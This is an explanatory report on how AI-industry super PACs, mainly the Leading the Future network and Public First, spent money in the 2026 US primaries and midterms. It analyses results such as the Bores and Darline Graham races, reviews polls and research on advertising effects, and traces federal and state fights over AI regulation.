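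Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for the Manhattan House seat of the retiring Jerry Nadler. The district is so Democratic that the primary on June 23, 2026 would almost certainly decide who went to Congress. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores came a close second in a field of five, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

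| Who spent | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Public First network | For Bores | $13–15 million |
| All AI safety groups, including Public First | For Bores | $19 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | For Lasher | $10 million |

Public First's spending is given as a range because two counts differ. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million.

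Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. Bloomberg's gift made up most of the difference, bringing the outside money against Bores or for Lasher to about $18 million. These sums exclude spending by the candidates' own campaigns.

The network began attacking Bores in late 2025 but spent most of its money against him much later. Campaign Legal Center's figures imply that by April 20, Think Big had paid at most $5.2 million for independent expenditures on all its candidates, including $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., whose Illinois primary was in March. That leaves at most $3.8 million against Bores. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him in total, so it must have paid more than half of that after April 20, nearly all of it in the nine weeks before the vote. Public First's spending also came late. Its Democratic arm spent about $13 million between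 April and June, much of it to support Bores. Voters saw the heaviest attacks and the heaviest support at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Why Bores lost

Supporters of AI regulation say the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

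Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, made a similar case the day before the vote. She argued that Fairshake's attacks had worked because few voters pay attention to cryptocurrency, so nobody rallied to its targets. Many Americans do care about AI, she argued, so an attack by the industry could make them more likely to support the candidate it targeted.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, doubts that AI is a top priority for voters. He told Rogelberg that both networks had failed, because Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat and Public First could not say it had elected a champion of regulation. Rogelberg also notes that Lasher had been expected to win, which is another possible explanation for the result.

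When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto didn't explain it. He said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin, an opponent of the group, guessed from this silence that it knew it had not caused the defeat. The silence was unusual for a group modeled on Fairshake, since a super PAC that wants to frighten other politicians has good reason to claim a victory like this one. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Fairshake announced almost immediately that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

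Bores's rise in the polls is weak evidence of a backlash by itself, because little-known candidates often gain support as a campaign goes on and he also had $19 million of advertising in his favor. But given the timing, both sides could be partly right. Becoming the industry's first target may have made him well known over the winter, and the network's spring advertisements may then have cost him votes.

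The result changed little for AI policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The network's money may still have influenced other politicians, who could see what happened to Bores after he led on regulation. Kovacevich considers sending them that signal part of the purpose. But according to a press report that Encode AI reprinted, one person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again. The network spent almost nothing on attacks after June, and other candidates should be less worried if it does not intend to repeat the campaign.

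### South Carolina's Senate race

Darline Graham became a candidate because her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died on July 11. He had won the Republican nomination for a fifth term on June 9. On July 13, on President Trump's recommendation, Governor Henry McMaster appointed Darline Graham, who led the state's Commission for the Blind, to serve the rest of her brother's term. Silverman and Frank (2026), in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*, write that Trump appointed her, but only the governor could do that.

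Republicans then needed a new nominee for the next term. They held a special primary on August 11, after a three-week campaign, and a runoff on August 25. Graham won the runoff against Congressman Ralph Norman with 52.5 percent of the vote. American Mission spent part of the network's $5.2 million on ads for her during the runoff.

Her Democratic opponent was Annie Andrews, a pediatrician. On election night the Associated Press projected that Andrews would win. Broderick (2026) called the win an upset in *Democrat Annie Andrews notches upset win in South Carolina Senate race*. Andrews received 51.1 percent of the vote and Graham 46.6 percent. Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier, and no Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1998.

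### Data centers in the campaign

Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname fitted, because nearly half of the network's spending on Graham came from Building the Future, its committee for supporters of data centers. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article by two organizers who campaign against the industry, cites a New York Times report that data center companies were also supporting Graham.

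Data centers were unpopular well beyond South Carolina. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters around the country sided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Merchant also quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against data centers or technology companies. Andrews's attack was therefore part of a wider Democratic message, and she might have used it even if the network had spent nothing.

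Graham also ran in a very bad year for her party. Democrats won control of Congress, and the country was just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested (Yglesias, 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*). In South Carolina, Republicans led the combined House vote by about 21 points in 2024 and by less than 3 in 2026. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists no Leading the Future money in the Senate races in Ohio, Iowa, Texas and Kansas, where Republicans also lost seats.

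But the national swing does not explain the whole result, because other Republicans on the same ballot did better:

| South Carolina, November 3, 2026 | Republican | Democrat | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 51.6% | 47.1% | Republican by 4.5 points |
| House, all seven districts | 50.7% | 48.1% | Republican by 2.6 points |
| Senate | 46.6% | 51.1% | Democrat by 4.5 points |

Graham lost by about 92,000 votes and received about 99,000 fewer than Alan Wilson, the Republican who won the governor's race. Her margin was nine points worse than his, so something about her, her opponent or her campaign must have affected the result.

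Data centers are one possible reason, but critics also questioned Graham's qualifications, and many voters may have just liked Andrews. The comparison with Wilson can't separate these explanations or show whether the network's advertising helped or hurt Graham. She might have lost by more without it, or money from a pro-data-center committee might have made Andrews's nickname more convincing.

The seat still looked reliably Republican when American Mission started supporting Darline Graham, but polls had tightened considerably by mid-October, when Building the Future began its advertising. The network may have been trying to rescue a candidate it had expected to win easily.

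### The early primaries

In March, the network's results had looked much better. Texas and North Carolina held their primaries on March 3 and Illinois on March 17.

| Candidate | Seat | Network's spending | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Open House seat in Texas | At least $747,000 | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 | Won |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois's 8th District | $1.1 million | Won |
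| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois's 2nd District | $1.4 million | Lost |

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) contrasted the network's wins in Texas and North Carolina with Public First's mixed results. Three Texas candidates backed by Public First went to runoffs. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee, for whom Public First had spent $1.6 million, led by only about 1,000 votes.

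Leading the Future cited these wins to claim an early victory. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that the claim would impress mainly people who did not follow politics in the two states closely. It could still warn candidates who had not yet settled their views on AI. A group whose candidates win by wide margins will look stronger on election night than one whose candidates are in close races, even if its money had less effect on the results.

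Technology-funded groups did worse in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported that the involvement of AI and cryptocurrency groups in the primaries itself became controversial. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary, and she won. Leading the Future's network spent the most in the state in support of Jackson, who lost.

Buckhout won her primary, so a count of primaries lists her as a success. She lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, even though her district had been redrawn to favor Republicans. White reports that Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by technology workers, spent $612,000 against her in the general election, more than Leading the Future's network had spent to get her nominated.

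### How a win rate can mislead

Suppose a super PAC backs candidates in ten races. Nine are in safe seats, and each has a 98 percent chance of winning without help. The super PAC spends $100,000 on each of these nine and $4 million on the tenth candidate, who has an even chance. The nine favorites win, as they would have anyway, and the tenth loses.

The super PAC can truthfully announce that it won 90 percent of its races. Yet it changed no result, and only $0.9 million of its $4.9 million, or 18 percent, went to winners. A better test compares the number of wins with the number to expect without the money, which is the sum of the candidates' chances:

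9 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.50 = 9.32

With nine wins, the super PAC did slightly worse than expected. A group that backed ten candidates with even chances and won six races would have a win rate of only 60 percent, but one more win than expected. That extra win could easily be luck, but effective spending would produce the same kind of result.

Fairshake's 2026 record looks much like the first super PAC's. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White, whose count differs slightly, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to backing candidates who lost.

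### The network's own record

By July 9, Leading the Future's network had backed 28 candidates, CNBC reported. Twenty-five had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and only Jackson had lost, a win rate of 96 percent in the primaries held by then.

The record for the whole election cycle depends on what counts as a win. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts a race as a success if a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost, so Bores's defeat is a success. The network has at least three failures among its 50 candidates: Jackson, Buckhout and Darline Graham, who together received about $7.1 million.

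| Way of counting | Results the network wanted |
|---|---|
| Supported candidates, primaries held by July 9 | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| All candidates, whole cycle | At most 47 of 50 (94%) |
| All dollars, whole cycle | At most $30.5 million of $37.6 million (81%) |
| Dollars without the Bores race | At most $22.3 million of $29.4 million (76%) |
| Contested general elections with network spending by October 26 | 0 of 1 |

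These figures are upper limits because further losses would lower them. The morning after the election, for example, Montana's 1st District was still too close to call. American Mission had spent $590,428 there on Aaron Flint, a Republican. The count of 50 also includes Lindsey Graham's primary as a win, although he died before the November election.

The Bores race makes up 22 percent of the network's spending, so how it is counted has a large effect on the success rate. A critic could argue that replacing one sponsor of the RAISE Act with another was not a success. On that view, at most 59 percent of the money achieved its purpose. The network could answer that it made an opponent's campaign much more expensive, but that is different from choosing who sits in Congress.

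Graham's race is the only contested general election in the table. She lost, so the network's win rate in that category is zero, but one race is far too few to support a conclusion about its advertising. Buckhout's race was also competitive in November, though the network had spent its money on her primary. According to WIRED, the network spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where White found that AI and cryptocurrency groups were undefeated. Those wins raise the win rate but provide almost no evidence that the money had an effect.

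Which seats count as safe or contested also depends on when they were rated. Citation Needed uses late-October ratings from the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, but a super PAC often has to choose its candidates months earlier, when seats such as Graham's and Flint's still looked safe.

### What the primaries add

The primaries are the strongest part of the network's record. By early July it had spent $24.7 million, and only $1.4 million of that, about 6 percent, had gone to a candidate who had lost, Jackson. By comparison, only 54 percent of all outside money in 2026 congressional primaries backed the eventual nominee, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). By White's count, 64 percent of the $48.5 million that cryptocurrency groups put into competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners.

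Leading the Future's network may have advertised well, but may also have picked easier races. It spent about $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and nearly $1 million on Joseph Morelle, both sitting members of Congress from New York. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly beat challengers. Even in an open seat, a network that studies polls before choosing whom to back will tend to choose candidates who are already ahead.

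Forecasters' ratings give a rough idea of how a general election would have gone without the money. Primaries rarely have comparable ratings, so there is no good way to estimate how many of the 25 wins would have happened anyway. Gober's crowded Texas primary is a more plausible case of influence than Torres's, because the network paid for nearly half of the advertising that supported him, but there is no way to know how he would have done without American Mission.

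Success measured in dollars also differs from success measured in races when groups spend heavily on a few hard contests. White's *Election results* shows this for the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs combined. In the primaries for 88 seats, they met their goals in 80, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their $133.8 million in primary spending was on the winning side.

### The post-election verdicts

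After the election, most accounts described the technology industry's spending as a failure. White found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning sides.

Little of that money came from Leading the Future. Cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, where Sherrod Brown won back a seat in the Senate. Leading the Future's network was involved in only two of the twelve races, those in South Carolina and North Carolina's 1st District. Both candidates it supported lost, but the nine losses across the twelve races mainly reflect the performance of Fairshake and other groups.

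In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan summarizes, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in TIME, concluded that pro-AI super PACs "struggled to turn spending into victories" and that opposition to data centers had helped shape key races.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First's own record was mixed. It supported Bores, and it spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, a Republican who lost in November, in an Alabama primary. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel, a supporter of AI regulation.

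Party explains many of the results that these verdicts describe. PaidForPolitics used filings through November 13 to measure what share of each group's general-election spending backed winners. SLF PAC, which supports Republicans in Senate races, spent $345.1 million, only 3 percent of it on the winning side. WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart, spent $281.5 million, all of it on the winning side. Neither figure measures how well the group's advertisements worked, because almost any group that backed Republicans in close races would have done badly that year. The same caution applies to the losses of Graham and Buckhout.

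PaidForPolitics also found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent. Donors prefer to support likely winners, so this figure may overstate how much the money helped. Several groups also often spend in the same race, which makes it hard to credit a win to any one of them. In South Carolina, for example, Trump's super PAC also supported Graham, so the AI network could not have claimed sole credit if he had won.

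Leading the Future's record looks better when judged by its stated aim of building a "deep bench" of allies, because an ally in a safe seat serves that aim as well as one in a contested seat. Dozens of candidates the network supported won their primaries or their seats, but the win rate doesn't show how many of them needed the network's help or how many will vote as it hopes.

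## What polls and experiments say about whether such spending changes votes

Many voters tell pollsters that AI money would turn them against a candidate, but studies of real campaigns find that advertising usually helps the candidate it supports, by a small amount.

### Polls on AI rules and AI money

A Politico poll from April 2026 is especially useful because neither side in the fight over AI rules paid for it. The polling firm, Public First, is independent of the super PAC network of the same name. Two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers to impose strict regulations on the AI industry or set broad principles for it, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a copy of Politico's article. That figure combines two different positions, since someone who wants only broad principles might accept a fairly light federal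 law. Forty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, with little difference between Kamala Harris's 2024 voters (49 percent) and Trump's (46 percent).

Respondents to the poll also chose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. But the question identified the backers and their goals, which voters rarely know. Only 9 percent of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, while 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association. Respondents most often named oil and gas as the industry spending the most on the midterms.

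Opponents of the network paid for polls with more dramatic results. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group connected to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, surveyed likely voters in three states with close Senate races. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would cross party lines to support someone firmly opposed to AI companies and new data centers.

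As Landymore describes it, the question is about a donation that a super PAC could not legally make. Voters might judge a candidate less harshly for an independent advertisement, because the candidate cannot refuse it.

Demand Progress (2025), which campaigns against preemption, asked about a bill that would "prevent states from passing their own laws regulating artificial intelligence", and respondents appear to have opposed it by 52 to 35 percent. A question that introduced the same bill as a single national standard could well have produced a closer result. Demand Progress also reports that, in the same poll, 61 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed such a bill.

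In toss-up House districts, 81 percent of voters supported regulatory guardrails and 8 percent chose no regulation, according to *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. This result does little to show which side voters favor, because Leading the Future also says it wants "strong and smart guardrails". *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a poll with the same problem, since people can agree on safety measures and still disagree about whether Congress should override the states.

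### Polls on data centers

Seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community in a May Gallup survey, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in its November exit polls called data centers a major factor in their vote. Yet only 3 percent had named them as the country's most important issue in an October NBC News poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

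These results are compatible because a voter can have several "major factors" but only one "most important issue". In Emerson College Polling's July survey, *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 84 percent of respondents to the top-issue question named the economy, immigration, health care or threats to democracy. Reason adds that some anger about data centers probably shows up as concern about the cost of living, because people expect the centers to raise electricity prices.

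It is harder to tell whether this anger changed votes. CBS News found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, paid for an exit poll by Hart Research that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But voters can prefer a party's position on data centers and still choose whom to vote for based on other issues.

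Comparisons of candidates have similar problems. Reason cites an analysis posted on X that found Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that so many candidates had turned against data centers that the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in harder races may instead have been more willing to try the message.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had pro-AI records. This would be good evidence of a backlash only if Republicans who kept their seats were noticeably less favorable to AI. Newsweek's ratings show that Republicans in Congress generally favor data centers, so many of those who lost would be supporters even if no voter had cared about the issue.

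| Pollster | Sponsor's side | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Politico | None | April 2026 | Americans nationwide |
| Tavern Research, for Demand Progress | Against preemption | November 24–25, 2025 | 2,257 likely voters, online |
| Guardrails Action | Against AI money | Published by October 8, 2026 | Over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio |
| AI Policy Institute | For AI regulation | February 2026 (state poll) | Voters in Senate battlegrounds and toss-up House districts |
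| Gallup | None | May 2026 | Americans nationwide |
| Emerson College Polling | None | July 19–20, 2026 | 1,100 likely voters |
| NBC News | None | October 2026 | Voters nationwide |
| CBS News exit polls | None | November 2026 | Midterm voters |
| Hart Research, for Climate Power | Climate advocacy | November 2026 | Battleground voters |

The results of all four polls sponsored by advocacy groups lean against the network's agenda. Think Big also paid for polling, but campaign groups usually keep their results private. Advocacy groups have a reason to publish the polls that suit them, so their figures are best treated as a high estimate of public hostility.

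### Why disliking a donor need not decide a vote

A candidate loses a vote over AI money only if the voter learns about the money, cares about it more than about the candidate's party and other positions, and has an acceptable alternative. The first condition alone limits the number of votes lost. If 9 percent of voters have heard of Leading the Future and three-quarters of them would hold its support against a candidate, that is less than 7 percent of voters, and some of those would never have voted for the candidate anyway.

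This is a crude estimate. The 9 percent comes from April, before the heaviest advertising against Alex Bores, and awareness was probably much higher in his district by June. Opponents can also raise awareness. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Politico that his party should "make their spending an issue", as Annie Andrews later did in South Carolina. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, said that many people don't judge the money until they realize where it comes from.

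Answers to "would this make you less likely to vote for the candidate?" also tend to overstate the effect. The question draws attention to a single fact, and respondents can use it to express disapproval without meaning to change their vote. Acting on a dislike of AI companies is much easier for a Republican in a primary, where the alternative is another Republican, than in November, when it means accepting a Democrat.

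### How much advertising changes votes

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments in which researchers randomly chose which voters would receive visits, calls, mail or advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. But few of the experiments tested television, and Kalla and Broockman wrote that "more evidence" on it "would clearly be welcome".

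Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 participants watched either campaign video advertisements or an unrelated one. On average, the campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero.

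But most voters already have firm opinions about presidential candidates. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examined more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018, including 3,859 for the House. It measured how many more advertisements one party's side aired than the other in the last two months of the campaign, including those from outside groups.

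Campaigns often advertise where they expect to do well, so a simple comparison of advertising and votes would mislead. One of the study's methods compares neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Such counties tend to have similar voters, but their residents see different amounts of advertising because stations sell time for the whole market. The other method uses all counties and adjusts for each county's usual vote and for events that affect the whole state or district that year. The two methods give similar results for an advantage of 100 airings:

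| Office | Gain in vote share |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 percentage points |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points |
| House | 0.08–0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points |

An advertisement therefore has several times as much effect in a House race as in a presidential race. Surveys in the same study suggest this is because voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so they are more likely to learn something new from an advertisement. The study found little sign that advertising worked by changing which party's supporters turned out.

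These are averages, and some advertisements work much better than others. Bird and Peress (2025) note in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* that Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found large differences across 146 experiments. A group with plenty of money can test many versions and air the most effective ones, so the average may understate what the network could achieve.

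### Are primaries different?

The network spent most of its money on primaries, which Sides and colleagues excluded. Advertising might matter more in primaries because voters can't choose by party, as many do in general elections, and many House candidates are unknown to most voters. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact had more consistently positive effects in primaries.

Bird and Peress tested the idea on presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016, using survey data from more than 800,000 people. Television markets cross state lines, so some people see advertisements meant for a neighboring state that votes earlier. Because the candidates were not targeting these people, the researchers could separate the effect of the advertising from the campaigns' choice of targets.

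Bird and Peress found that advertising worked in presidential primaries, but no better than in general elections, and somewhat less well judged by the most comparable earlier estimate. This counts against the idea that the lack of party labels makes a large difference by itself. But presidential primaries get heavy news coverage, and their leading candidates are far better known than someone like Chris Gober was in Texas. Voters in a House primary have neither party labels nor much other information, so advertising could still have a larger effect there than Bird and Peress found.

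Bird and Peress's results on attacks are especially relevant to New York. Candidates who were polling well generally lost support when another strong candidate attacked them, but candidates with low support usually gained. Survey respondents also gave long-shot candidates a better chance of winning after seeing attacks on them. Bird and Peress argue that this happens because an attack makes its target look like a serious contender, which can outweigh the criticism in a crowded race.

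Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network attacked him, which fits this pattern. The same research suggests that attacks could have hurt Bores once he was a leading candidate, which is when most of the spending occurred. The comparison is imperfect because Bird and Peress studied attacks by rival candidates, and a super PAC is not on the ballot.

### A worked estimate

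Suppose 100,000 people vote in a primary between two evenly matched candidates. A super PAC's advertising gives one of them an advantage of 1,000 gross rating points, which means that the average person sees ten more advertisements for that candidate than for the opponent. For an even two-candidate primary, Bird and Peress estimate that this many positive advertisements would raise the candidate's share of the vote by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points:

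100,000 × 0.017 = 1,700 votes

100,000 × 0.030 = 3,000 votes

Each vote gained is also one that the opponent loses, so the gap between them changes by twice as much, 3,400 to 6,000 votes.

If the opponent's allies respond with three-quarters as much advertising, the advantage falls to 250 points and the change in the gap falls to between 850 and 1,500 votes.

| Advantage in advertising | Votes gained | Change in the gap |
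|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1,700–3,000 | 3,400–6,000 |
| 250 points | 425–750 | 850–1,500 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

When both sides spend heavily, extra money achieves less, mainly because the other side usually responds and the advantage disappears. Sides and colleagues found little evidence that each additional advertisement has less effect than the one before, except at very high volumes.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

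- The 100,000 voters are a round number, not the turnout in any particular race.
- The effect in a House primary is the same as in a presidential one. It may be larger.
- The advertising runs shortly before the vote. Earlier studies found that most of the effect fades within about two weeks.
- The effect grows in proportion to the advantage.
- Only two candidates are running. With more, votes lost by one can go to a third.

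Bird and Peress's range for attack advertisements is much wider, from 0.4 to 4.1 points, which would change the gap by 800 to 8,200 votes. Calvin put Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning, so if the network's attacks had an effect in this range, they could have decided the race or made almost no difference. Outside money on the two sides was nearly equal, so all the advertising together could have had almost no net effect even if the network's ads lost Bores thousands of votes.

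The example uses the number of advertisements people see instead of dollars because the price of reaching a voter varies. Sides and colleagues estimate that advertising costs about $200 per additional vote in a Senate race. At that price, the $8.2 million against Bores would have moved 41,000 votes, which is implausibly many in a primary with 100,000 voters. Reaching a voter in his district is more expensive because New York City stations charge for an audience of millions, most of whom live outside it.

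The $200 figure fits South Carolina's Senate race better. If the network had spent all $5.2 million of its support for Darline Graham on general-election television and nobody had countered it, she would have gained about 26,000 votes and narrowed the gap by up to 52,000, but she lost by about 92,000. The real effect was probably smaller, because part of the money went to the runoff and super PACs usually pay more than candidates for airtime.

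### How far the research applies to an AI super PAC

Most of the network's ads did not mention AI and resembled ordinary campaign ads, so research on campaign advertising should apply to them fairly well. An ad calling Gober a "MAGA warrior" could appeal to Republicans who had no opinion on preemption. In safe seats with clear favorites, the ads probably made the victory somewhat larger. In a close, crowded primary where the other side had little money, a few thousand votes could have decided the nominee.

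An unfamiliar sponsor may even be an advantage. Bird and Peress cite Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2015), who argued that attacks from independent groups are particularly effective because voters are less likely to blame the candidate who benefits. In an earlier experiment (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky found that an attack ad from an unknown group could become less effective when people learned who had paid for it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, however, found that an ad's sponsor made little difference. If disclosure does weaken attacks, names such as Think Big protect the network's ads only until an opponent or a reporter explains who is behind them.

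The research applies least well when the sponsor becomes an issue in the campaign. Sides and colleagues compare counties that saw more advertising with counties that saw less. If news coverage of AI money turned voters against Graham throughout South Carolina, it would have affected both kinds of county, and their method would have missed it. The method would also miss the donations and publicity that an attack can bring to its target. Such a backlash could cancel out a gain of one or two points from the advertisements, but neither the polls nor the advertising studies measure how large it was in 2026.

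## What lawmakers, donors and the White House did

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the law the Leading the Future network most wanted, a national AI framework that would override state rules. New York and California had adopted AI safety laws, and Democrats had won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

### Federal preemption since 2025

| Period | Congress and the White House | States |
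|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Senate removes a ban on state AI rules from the budget bill | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| September 2025 | | California adopts an AI safety law |
| November–December 2025 | Preemption fails to get into the defense bill; Trump issues an executive order | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| Early 2026 | White House sends Congress a preemption framework | White House presses a Utah legislator to drop an AI bill |
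| June 2026 | Two House members release a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | The Utah legislator wins his state Senate race |

In spring 2025, House Republicans made the first attempt to block state AI regulation by putting a ten-year ban on it in President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill went through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some fiscal measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pushed for limits on state AI laws in the Senate's version, The Texas Tribune reported, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove them. Opposition to the limits was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal. Leading the Future registered about six weeks later.

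Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. House leaders considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but left it out of the final text in December. The defeat came around the time the network announced its $10 million campaign for preemption, its first large effort to influence Congress directly.

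Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a state willing to risk a lawsuit and lose the grants could keep its rules.

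The order also asked Trump's advisers for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. The proposal urged Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to The Texas Tribune. With it, the president officially backed the network's main goal, but Congress would still decide the details.

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would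 preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

The draft would give the industry temporary relief from state rules in exchange for federal inspection of the largest developers. Labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though Trahan is a Democrat. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

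Part of the dispute was about which state laws the freeze would cover. Tech Times described it as a freeze on consumer protections, while GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described it as covering laws related to AI development. If it covered only laws related to AI development, it would probably suspend the RAISE Act, which regulates how developers manage the risks of their models, but a state law on how employers use AI in hiring would be more likely to stay in force.

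By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but saw no quick path to a law. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters will have to start again.

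### What Democratic control changes

Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. They will also control reconciliation, the procedure Republicans tried to use in 2025 to preempt state laws. Republican leaders will no longer be able to insert a ban on those laws into a large bill without Democratic support.

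Democrats can't pass their own version alone either, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers. A federal law before 2029 will therefore almost certainly need support from both parties. It would most likely be another trade like the June draft, perhaps with stronger safeguards or a narrower freeze.

Brian Roberts of the University of Texas told The Texas Tribune before the election that the effect of AI money on policy would depend on which party won the majority and which committees the new members joined. The network did badly on the first count, because it had spent 64 percent of its support money on Republicans, who will be in the minority. But the Democrats it supported may now be more useful to it than it expected, because preemption can't pass without Democratic votes.

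### What the states did

Within four months of Leading the Future's launch, two of the four states where it had planned to begin work adopted safety laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's governor signed one in September, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December.

The RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to Michigan Public. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, before the network existed. Hochul still signed it after the network had chosen the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target.

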